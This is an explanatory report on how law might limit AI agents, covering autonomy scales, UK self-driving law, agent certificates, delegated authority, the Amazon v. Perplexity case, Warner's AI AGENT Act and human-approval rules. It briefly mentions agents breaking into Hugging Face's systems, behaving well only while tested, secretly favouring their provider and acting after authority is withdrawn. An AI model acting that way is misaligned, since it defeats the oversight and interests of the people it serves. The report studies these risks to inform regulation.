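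Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have agency, because philosophers usually explain intentional action by beliefs and desires, and AI systems are not known to have such mental states. They therefore prefer to speak of autonomy. They also infer that the philosophical case for valuing agency cannot be weighed against the risks. So researchers who are sceptical about machine minds have arrived at a near-ban without assuming that an agent would turn against anyone. People who fear that agents will acquire goals of their own could support the same near-ban.

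Some opponents of a ban on fully autonomous AI argue that building complete agents would teach us about human intelligence, or that strong AI could compensate for human error. Others believe that artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, would be fully autonomous by nature, so a ban would block it and its possible benefits. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

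The two five-step scales can rank the same agent very differently. Feng and colleagues' example agent can run code at every level, even those where the user closely directs it. Mitchell and colleagues' scale places an agent that writes and runs a short script to compare chair prices on the top step, above an agent that spends the company's money through a fixed set of functions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but their scale does not account for that danger. A statute that referred to "level 5 agents" without naming the scale would be almost meaningless.

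### How a level becomes law

The best-developed example is driving. In 2014 the engineering body SAE International issued a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full. According to its summary, *Automated Driving*, the key distinction is between level 2, where the human driver still performs part of the driving task, and level 3, where the system performs all of it. The human's part at level 2 includes supervising the automation, according to SAE's slides for the US road safety regulator. The summary calls the levels descriptive and technical, not legal, so they have no legal effect until a legislature attaches consequences to them.

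The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches one. Its test for self-driving does not mention the SAE levels. It draws a single line, close to SAE's boundary between levels 2 and 3, and a vehicle satisfies the test if it meets two conditions:

- someone designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature will allow it to travel autonomously
- it is capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally

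Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings, ready to intervene immediately. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should not pass the Act's test, because somebody is still watching the road. The test includes the word "intention", but it refers to the intention of the people who made the vehicle, which investigators can look for in design documents, as they would with any other product.

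The Secretary of State assesses the vehicle for particular places and conditions, so the same car might pass on a motorway and fail on a country lane. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The minister must write principles for judging this, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

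Responsibility moves once the minister authorises the vehicle. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) describes the test and the other requirements as conditions for that change. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a body of good repute and sound finances that is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The person in the seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives itself.

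The vehicle can demand that she take control within a set period, after which she is normally answerable for the driving again. Her immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, where she chooses to leave the vehicle, or driving offences if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the feature outside its authorised places. It also does not excuse her if she is unfit or unqualified to drive.

The Act also defines when a vehicle with no driver breaks the rules of the road. The vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if an individual were in control. For offences, the Act specifies that nothing can be proved about this imaginary individual's mental state. An investigator can compare the car's speed with the limit without asking what the car was trying to do, so people who disagree completely about machine minds could apply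 the rule in the same way. If the car has committed an infraction, the minister may change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

Nobody will be able to say how well the scheme works for some time. The policy institute Interface, whose *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar approach to agents, noted in April 2025 that automated vehicles were not yet in use on British roads. A revised text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marked the whole part on authorisation "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

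### What software agents lack

Interface sorts agents into five levels and recommends shifting liability from users to developers as users lose control. In its executive summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but a later passage still counts users of level 3 agents as "in charge". The UK Act avoids this confusion about middle levels because its test has a single threshold.

Interface lists several reasons why the comparison with cars is imperfect. Cars operate in a fairly bounded domain, and the UK requires a vehicle to be authorised before its user gains any protection. No comparable regime exists for agents, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe and must choose more carefully. If less control always meant less liability, people might deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly, believing that somebody else would pay. Interface therefore wants both users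 and developers to keep some responsibility.

Almost every part of the UK test for self-driving cars is hard to apply to software agents, because they have no equivalent of the road. The minister can authorise a car for motorways because a motorway is a recognisable kind of place. A purchasing agent may visit a supplier's shop, an auction site and a chat window in the same hour, and a website redesign can change its surroundings overnight. An investigator can check a car's driving against a long list of traffic infractions, but there is no equivalent code for how an agent should buy furniture. "Careful and competent" has a settled meaning for drivers, but a regulator would have to find a different human standard for each job an agent does, such as booking travel or rewriting a contract.

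Handing back control is also harder for an agent than for a car. Under the UK scheme, an automated car that issues a demand to take over must keep driving safely in the meantime, and must deal safely with a user who does not respond. It can often slow down and stop. An agent that has ordered the chairs and cancelled the old supplier's contract, but has not yet arranged delivery, may have no safe place to stop, and its user needs to read what it has done before she can take over sensibly.

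These difficulties are smaller for agents with narrow jobs. A regulator could authorise an agent to buy office supplies from listed suppliers up to a fixed sum, because those conditions would define the setting in which it operates, as a road does for a car. The regulator could not do the same for a general assistant without first dividing the assistant's work into tasks.

### Where the levels can mislead

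The people who assign an autonomy level may benefit from a particular result. US policy guidance in 2016 left manufacturers to determine their own vehicles' SAE level, as Mobility Engineering reported in *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The regulator would review the result and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed. ExxonMobil's reviewers rate their own company's systems, which is reasonable when the company bears most of the loss. If a law makes developers more liable at higher levels, they gain by claiming a low one. Interface hopes the added liability will encourage developers to build in approval steps, but a developer could also add a confirmation box that nobody reads and claim the lower level.

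That confirmation box also shows that people may not use a system as its designers intended. The international version of the driving standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, assigns roles according to how the system is meant to be used. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. This rule makes sense for assigning duties, since otherwise she could escape hers by neglecting them, but it is a poor guide to risk. A manager who approves 40 orders a day without opening them still has the role of approver, but her agent is in effect buying alone. Feng and colleagues raise this problem, and the evidence on how well approval works belongs with the rules that require it. They also note that in a company's safety tests, an agent that earns money by itself may look more dangerous than one that needs a person's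 approval first, but the risks are similar if approval takes a single easy click.

One agent can also work at several levels at once. The purchasing agent might reorder printer paper without asking, request approval for chairs and only give advice about a lease. *Driving Automation Definitions*, from the legal scholarship site Newly Possible, explains that driving levels apply to a vehicle's features, not to the vehicle itself. Safin and Balta apply the same reasoning to individual steps. A fixed pause before payment lowers the agent to the approver level at that step, and removing the pause moves it back towards the observer level. A rule should therefore assign levels to tasks or actions. Singapore's framework already describes a company that does this for requests to its IT support agent. The UK Act requires each authorisation to identify the feature, how the user switches it on and where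 it may operate.

For a legislator, the most serious flaw is that Feng and colleagues define a user as any human or AI that makes the initial request. If a budgeting agent asks the purchasing agent for chairs, reviews the basket and approves the payment, the purchasing agent is at the approver level, although no person has seen the order. It might even be at the collaborator level if the two programs exchange enough messages. Safin and Balta handle this case better, because in their scheme replacing a human who handles part of the work with another agent raises the system's effective autonomy. For legal purposes, only people should count as users, and the regulator should rate the whole chain of agents from the last human decision to the payment. Zheng and colleagues likewise assess the capability of a complete system, because a group of agents with modest abilities can achieve a complex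 aim that none of them could achieve alone.

### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue each agent an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a given combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" giving evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read. The issuer might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company.

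Outside testing would partly address the problem of self-assessment, and would examine conduct as well as design. Feng and colleagues suggest a procedure called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a required success rate, the testers place it at the observer level. If not, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting what the agent proposes, then offering more help in each round until the agent succeeds. The testers set the level according to the least user involvement the agent needed.

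This procedure can give a dangerously wrong answer because it mixes up skill and autonomy, which Feng and colleagues want to separate. Imagine a purchasing agent that accepts advice but never waits for it, and gets a third of its orders wrong. It fails the test when working alone and passes when a person helps plan the purchases, so the testers would place it at the consultant level. In the office, it would keep placing wrong orders without asking anyone. It needs help because it lacks skill, but the testers would certify it as if it were restrained. In a better test, the user would stay silent and the testers would record which actions the agent takes anyway. If a payment goes through, the agent is at the observer level for payments, however bad it is at choosing what to buy.

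Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Feng and colleagues require a renewal whenever the agent's technical specifications or environment change, with a faster procedure for minor updates. That is manageable for an agent that changes twice a year, but Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes agents that revise their own prompts, memory and skills while they work. He also points out that permission can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed. After a severe market disruption, for example, a company should lower the limits of a trading agent it approved for normal markets, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to recommendations. Shajari proposes software that keeps recalculating what the agent may do and rejects an order if the permission behind it has since shrunk. So far he has tested it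 only in simulated trading.

A certificate that states one maximum level of autonomy for a whole agent would be least informative for agents that do many things. A purchasing agent that reorders paper unsupervised would hold an observer-level certificate, and a supplier could not tell from it whether a person had approved an order for chairs. The certificate would be much more useful if it listed the agent's tasks and whether each action can take effect before a human has decided. A certifier can test that by trying to make a payment go through without human approval. The certifier cannot test in the same way whether the human paid attention, or guarantee that the agent will never find another way to pay.

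## What is limited when the law limits an agent's authority?

An office manager saves little time if she has to click to approve every payment a purchasing agent makes, so she would rather authorize one furniture order in advance. Delegated authority is an old legal tool for this. It is the power to act for someone, which that person grants and can withdraw. Sales staff and estate agents work under it. A limit on authority restricts what an agent is entitled to do, not what it is able to do, so an agent that holds the card number can still pay a seller it has no authority to buy from. The limit is only useful if somebody can block such a payment or discover it afterwards.

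### From grant to withdrawal

To delegate a power, a person must first have it. The manager can let the agent spend $3,000 because the company lets her spend at least that much. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. If the company rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the owner and can shut the agent down, while the manager can withdraw the agent's right to buy for her.

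She then sets the permission scope, a list of the actions, data, sums and time that her grant covers. Software can enforce the scope only if it is in a form the software can read, such as the digital credential in Singapore's payroll example. This credential is a small file that can carry the scope and a cryptographic signature. Before accepting an order, a seller's website can check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the file, and compare the order with the scope.

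Sellers have to learn that an agent's permission has been withdrawn, because an agent that misses the message still holds a credential they will accept. They can check with the company's system before each sale. Alternatively, the credential can expire after a few hours unless the manager renews it, which is simpler but lets a withdrawn permission keep working until the credential expires.

The purchasing agent may also pass on part of the job. Suppose it asks a freight agent run by another company to arrange delivery. The freight agent takes its instructions from the purchasing agent but ultimately acts for the manager. If it receives the purchasing agent's credential, it can also buy chairs. It should instead receive a narrower credential that covers one delivery to one address at up to $200 and stops working when the manager withdraws the original. A chain of agents stays within the authority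 the manager granted only if each agent passes on no more authority than it received.

### A scope for the purchasing agent

For the order of 20 chairs, the manager could write this scope:

| Term | What she allows | Where a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Three named furniture suppliers | The payee on the card statement |
| Goods | Up to 20 office chairs | The suppliers' invoices |
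| Sum | $3,000 in total, including tax and delivery | The card statement |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on Friday | The time of each order in the suppliers' records |
| Further delegation | None | Access records, if every program has its own credential |

An auditor can check the first four terms without forming an opinion about the agent. The evidence also comes from card companies and suppliers, so a gap in the agent's log does not prevent the check. Because the cap applies to the total, the agent cannot avoid it by splitting the order into two payments.

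The ban on further delegation is harder to police. If the agent gives its credential to another program, the supplier receives the same file and an ordinary-looking order. The breach is detectable only if each program must prove its identity with a key it cannot hand over, or if the vendor records everything the agent sends out.

No one can tell from a log whether the chairs are comfortable, whether the price was good or whether the agent tried hard to find a better one. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that a record of an agent's goals and reasoning could expose an agent that was secretly serving a platform, but that reliable explanations of this kind are not yet available. A scope of authority does not depend on such explanations if its terms cover only the agent's actions and not its reasons for them.

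### Amazon against Perplexity

A scope records what the user permits, but it does not settle whether a website has to deal with her agent. Amazon has been fighting the AI company Perplexity over that question since November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Later it tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

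Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity, and the customers' authorisation was not enough. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court suspended her order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

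The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, and it did not decide whose permission prevails. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon, so Perplexity never contacts Amazon directly. Perplexity also does not gain access by using the Assistant as its tool, because the user enters the store, with the Assistant's help. Because the law also carries criminal penalties, the judges resolved its ambiguities against liability. They worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose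 customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The judges also considered whether the Assistant could be the one gaining access. They answered that the law "contemplates access by a person", and that a tool does not become a person however advanced it is. Even someone who thinks the Assistant really wants to find a cheap kettle can accept this answer, because it depends on whom Congress meant to cover in 1986 and not on whether machines have goals.

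The ruling has left website owners worried about who is responsible for what agents do. In its unsuccessful request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that site owners had lost much of their power to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents, as MediaPost reported in *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software trade association filed a supporting brief, summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, and said the judges had ignored evidence that Perplexity controlled the Assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s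 AI Agents*.

The judges kept their ruling narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling was a preliminary assessment, that Amazon may still bring contract and tort claims, and that the result could differ for a company that controls its agent more closely or whose servers contact the website directly. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Amazon then amended its suit, and that on 1 December Judge Chesney's court dismissed part of it but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

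The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore rests on who enters the store. It leaves open whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal, and that refusal may still support a claim for breach of Amazon's terms. The outcome can also depend on the route messages take between three computers, a route the customer cannot see and has no reason to care about.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would settle this conflict for the largest websites by giving their users a right to send an agent. Warner's office released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June 2026, and he introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. He was its only sponsor, and it was still pending in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The quotations below come from the draft. The official record of the introduced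 version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the same title, length and cited statutes, and the firm's account of that version matches the draft on the right to delegate, the duties and the registration scheme.

The bill covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, describes an AI agent as a system that makes decisions "in service of a defined goal", but the legal definition does not contain that phrase. An official applying the definition would look for the user's authorisation, the limits on it and the means of cancelling it. Officials from all three camps in the dispute about goals would find the same things.

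If the law defines an agent by its authority, an agent that works without a documented scope may fall outside the definition, and so outside the duties that come with it. The bill tries to solve this by making compliance a condition of access to large platforms. A platform with more than 50 million US customers in a month must maintain an interface through which registered agents can act "on the same terms as a user", and it may turn unregistered agents away. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet's Assistant does. A provider that wants to avoid the duties could keep using that route for as long as the Ninth Circuit's ruling protects it.

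An agent would never have more access than its user, and platforms would keep some control. They could set security standards, and charge for heavy traffic if the fee was proportionate to the cost. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to give reasons, give the provider time to fix the problem (14 days, in brackets in the draft), and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

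Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use these interfaces. Even a person who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and either the FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft is unclear on whether an agent may start work before that evaluation. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could remove providers that break the rules from the register.

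The duties resemble those of a human trustee. An agent must protect the user's data and may not use it for advertising. It must keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can ask to see. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. Like the UK's standard for automated cars, this standard compares the software's conduct with a competent human's and requires no finding about its state of mind. Users cannot waive these duties, even by accepting a provider's terms of service.

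The duty of loyalty has a flaw that raises the dispute about goals. It forbids an agent to manage a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". On the role-play view, nothing can benefit a program. An interpretationist might answer that an agent benefits when it gets money or access that helps it reach its goals, but the FTC would then have to say what those goals were. The drafters probably meant the company behind the agent. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office would let providers earn money from affiliate links, which pay them for sending customers to a seller, so long as an agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's. But it is the company that has an interest in a referral fee. The clause would be clearer and easier to enforce if it named the provider, or anyone who pays the provider,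 instead of the agent. Officials could then compare the prices users paid with the fees the provider received.

Other parts of the loyalty duty avoid this difficulty. An agent may not cause reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. Officials can assess either breach from the instructions, the purchases and what a sensible customer would have expected.

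The bill assigns responsibility less completely than its list of duties suggests. The duties fall on the agent, but software cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies, and it answers to the FTC for a "pattern or practice" of violations. The bill does not say who bears the loss from a single bad purchase, and it leaves existing law, such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, to determine when an agent's order binds the user. A group of federal agencies would develop proposals on the harm that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or genuine mistake.

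The bill requires the user's "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation before an agent can delegate its authority. The agent that receives the authority takes on the same duties. If the manager has said nothing about freight, the purchasing agent may not hand the delivery to another company's agent. The text is less clear about whether this rule covers a second agent run by the same provider. It prohibits transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", and a provider could argue that the last four words apply to the whole list. On that reading, the provider could split one user's authority among a hundred of its own agents without asking her.

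### Knowing who is behind an agent

Permission is hard to verify if a website's operator cannot tell whether a visitor is an agent, or whose agent it is. Warner's bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop technical standards for credentials with limited scope, for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for passing on withdrawals of permission in real time. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the register as a way to establish human ownership of agents.

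After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which approaches identity through the organisations that run agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, it would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs and have organisations keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents. Gottheimer says companies should know "exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them and have federal civilian agencies apply them.

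The company could use an inventory to find an unknown program running on its network, even if the program has not yet broken a rule, and a permission scope to detect that a known agent has bought from the wrong seller. Neither check requires anyone to decide what the program wants. A registry run by the FTC depends on the agency's independence, which Goodman doubts after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. A platform or provider with political influence might find it easier to keep a favoured agent on the list.

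### Does it matter where the goals came from?

Ferreira makes a general argument for basing rules on authority. He classifies an agent as delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning that it acts on that person's behalf under an authorisation the person can revoke. Otherwise the agent is autonomous, even if a person originally supplied its goals. In his words, "Ownership and goal origin do not decide the form."

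A purchasing agent may keep favouring one supplier because of its training or because of an old instruction that its manager has forgotten. Either way, the manager granted the agent's authority and can withdraw it, and each purchase is either within the scope of that authority or outside it. The main legal questions are who is responsible for a purchase and who can stop the next one, and neither answer depends on where the preference came from.

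Withdrawing an agent's authority only changes what it is entitled to do, and it may go on buying if it has a goal of its own. Ferreira separates mandate from ownership to deal with this. He wants every agent, of whatever kind, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. The concern then becomes whether the shutdown will work, which a company can partly test by cancelling permission in the middle of a trial order. Cohen's warning about agents that recognise a test and behave well until it is over also applies here, so the origin of an agent's goals may still affect how far anyone should trust the result.

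Under this classification, if the chair order expires at 5 p.m. on Friday and the agent buys another chair on Saturday, it has become "autonomous" with no change in its software. Ferreira assigns responsibility for agents without a mandate to their owner, so the vendor would be responsible for Saturday's purchase. That gives vendors a good reason to make their agents stop on time. A statute should call the purchase "unauthorised", since "autonomous" already describes how far people are involved while an agent works. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and his definition of an agent also requires an internal organisation that includes intent. Lawmakers can adopt the mandate test without that definition.

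### Where a scope gives too little protection

Vague instructions are the most common difficulty. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. If she had set a limit of $300 a night, the bill would show whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Without a limit, somebody has to decide what she could reasonably have expected, perhaps from her previous bookings and the usual price of a good hotel. Goodman adds that shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how a user balances them. A court could decide what the user meant, but a lawsuit over one hotel bill costs more than the room. Default spending limits, which apply unless the user changes them, would prevent more of these disputes than a better definition of "good".

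A scope can also be so broad that it limits almost nothing. The permission "Manage my online shopping until I say otherwise" is written down, revocable and confined to one subject, but it sets no spending limit or end date. The bill requires agents to be "scope-limited" without saying how narrow a scope must be, and a hurried user is likely to accept whatever the provider suggests. The FTC could set the authorised scope for particular commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. For example, it might require every shopping permission to expire within a month and state a maximum sum. Until it did, protection would depend on the duties of loyalty and prudence, which apply whatever the user has agreed to.

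The hardest cases involve acts that are within the scope but defeat its purpose. Suppose a listed supplier's website asks the purchasing agent for its budget and the agent replies "$3,000". The supplier quotes $2,990 for 20 chairs that it sells to other customers for $2,200, and the agent accepts on Thursday. The purchase satisfies every term in the manager's scope, but she pays $790 more than other customers because the agent began by revealing the most it could spend, which a sensible buyer would not do.

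The duty of prudence covers this case, and an official could establish the breach from the messages and the supplier's other prices, but only if someone checks them. The draft makes an agent's records available to the user when she asks, and a manager who sees a bill under her limit has no reason to ask. She may also have told the agent to delete the records.

Suppose next that the agent reveals its budget only to this one supplier. Goodman warns that an agent's plausible mistake about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from a bias towards its own provider. A single order will not show which it is, but a thousand orders from different offices might show that the agent consistently overpays the same company. That pattern would justify making the provider correct the agent, whether it came from a quirk of training or a secret payment. Whether the provider also deserves a heavier penalty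 depends on what its staff knew, and their emails and accounts are better evidence of that than anything inside the agent.

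## When must a human approve, and does approval work?

A permission scope would not have prevented the office manager from paying $790 too much for her chairs, because the order broke none of its terms. She might have refused the order if she had seen it first and checked another supplier's price. A human approval requirement gives a person that chance, because actions of a named kind may not take effect until she approves them. Laws on automated systems often call for human oversight or human review instead, which can require much less than approval.

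### A dismissal under three laws

Suppose a company's software flags an employee, Daniel, as chronically absent based on his timecards, which do not show that he was on legally protected leave. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) uses a similar case to show what a human reviewer should catch. Whether a human must check for such errors depends on the law.

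| Law | When a person must be involved | What the law expects of the person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | To be able to monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | When a decision with serious effects on an individual would otherwise be fully automated | To take a real part in the decision, or in some cases to reconsider it on request | May 2018 |
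| California's SB 947 | When an employer relies mainly on automated output to discipline or fire someone | To corroborate the decision | 1 July 2027 |

Article 14 mainly concerns how developers build a system. Software that companies use to monitor or dismiss employees is high-risk under the Act, so developers must make it possible for people to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interrupt it with a stop button and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

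The article doesn't require anyone to review Daniel's case before he loses his job. The company could comply by giving a trained person the power to override the software and the time to watch how it performs. The article requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

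These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but EU legislators postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the annotated *Article 14* in the AI Act Documents collection, they will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

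An employer could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "confirm". European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their 2018 guidance, which requires more than a token gesture, from a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if Daniel's managers nearly always follow the software, its flag may count as the decision even though one of them signs the letter.

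California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If an employer relies on such a system "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading (enacted text in CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

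Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes corroboration as a check against other evidence, such as personnel files, but the statute also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS means the automated decision system. A reviewer could therefore count Daniel's absences on the same timecards, reach the same total and confirm the mistake. An earlier version, which the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis summarises, required an "independent investigation", which would have sent her to his personnel file, where the leave is on record.

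Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), expect that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the statute. They are probably right about a reviewer who checks nothing, but a reviewer who recounts the timecards does check something. A separate clause would also protect Daniel by forbidding employers to use these systems to violate labour law. He would receive written notice that the company relied primarily on software, and could request a description of the data used. He is the person most likely to notice that the leave is missing, but by then he will have lost his job.

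The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the system. The law does not define that word, as the National Law Review notes in *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, so an employer can claim that the flag was only one factor among several. To discourage this, the statute makes the employer prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts this burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from earlier drafts, which also covered gig workers, whose accounts a platform can close. A court would probably overlook the mismatch, but the employer's lawyer could argue over it.

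The California law will reach many workplaces. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management. The penalty is $500 per violation, which would matter little to a large employer unless prosecutors also sought damages.

An official can apply these rules without deciding whether AI has goals. SB 947 copies the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" into its definition of AI, but its definition of an automated decision system also covers statistical modelling and data analytics, so a spreadsheet formula that ranks employees might qualify. "Solely" and "primarily" describe how people reached a decision, so investigators can look at how long the reviewer spent on the case, which files she opened and how often she disagrees with the software.

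### Scoring a questionnaire but not interpreting it

California's legislature also tried to require approval for particular tasks. SB 903 would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary work. Under the final text, as described in Azra Bihorac's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an AI system would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or carry out triage or screening. It could have held therapeutic conversations without approval only if the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised it for that use and it complied with health privacy law.

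The system could, however, score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional. A common depression questionnaire has nine questions, each worth 0 to 3 points, so software could report a total of 14 out of 27. It could not use that total to judge the patient's condition or how urgently she needed care. Published tables class 14 as moderate, and looking that up takes no more skill than adding the points, but even printing "moderate" beside the score would seem to break the rule. An inspector could check compliance without deciding whether the software understands depression, by looking at what appears on the screen and whether a professional approved it.

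According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed SB 947. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, he objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". The industry group TechNet had made much the same complaint in August, describing a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care, at a time when every county in the state is short of behavioural health workers (Jefferson Public Radio, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026).

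Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, suggests that a counselling agent may work well in moderation but badly for somebody who uses it more than 12 hours a day. Bihorac, who supports requiring a clinician's approval, uses this example to argue that a clinician can tell those patients apart and the software cannot. This is a good argument when the clinician knows the patient, but a weaker one when the clinician approves a queue of strangers' scores, which is how a short-staffed clinic might comply.

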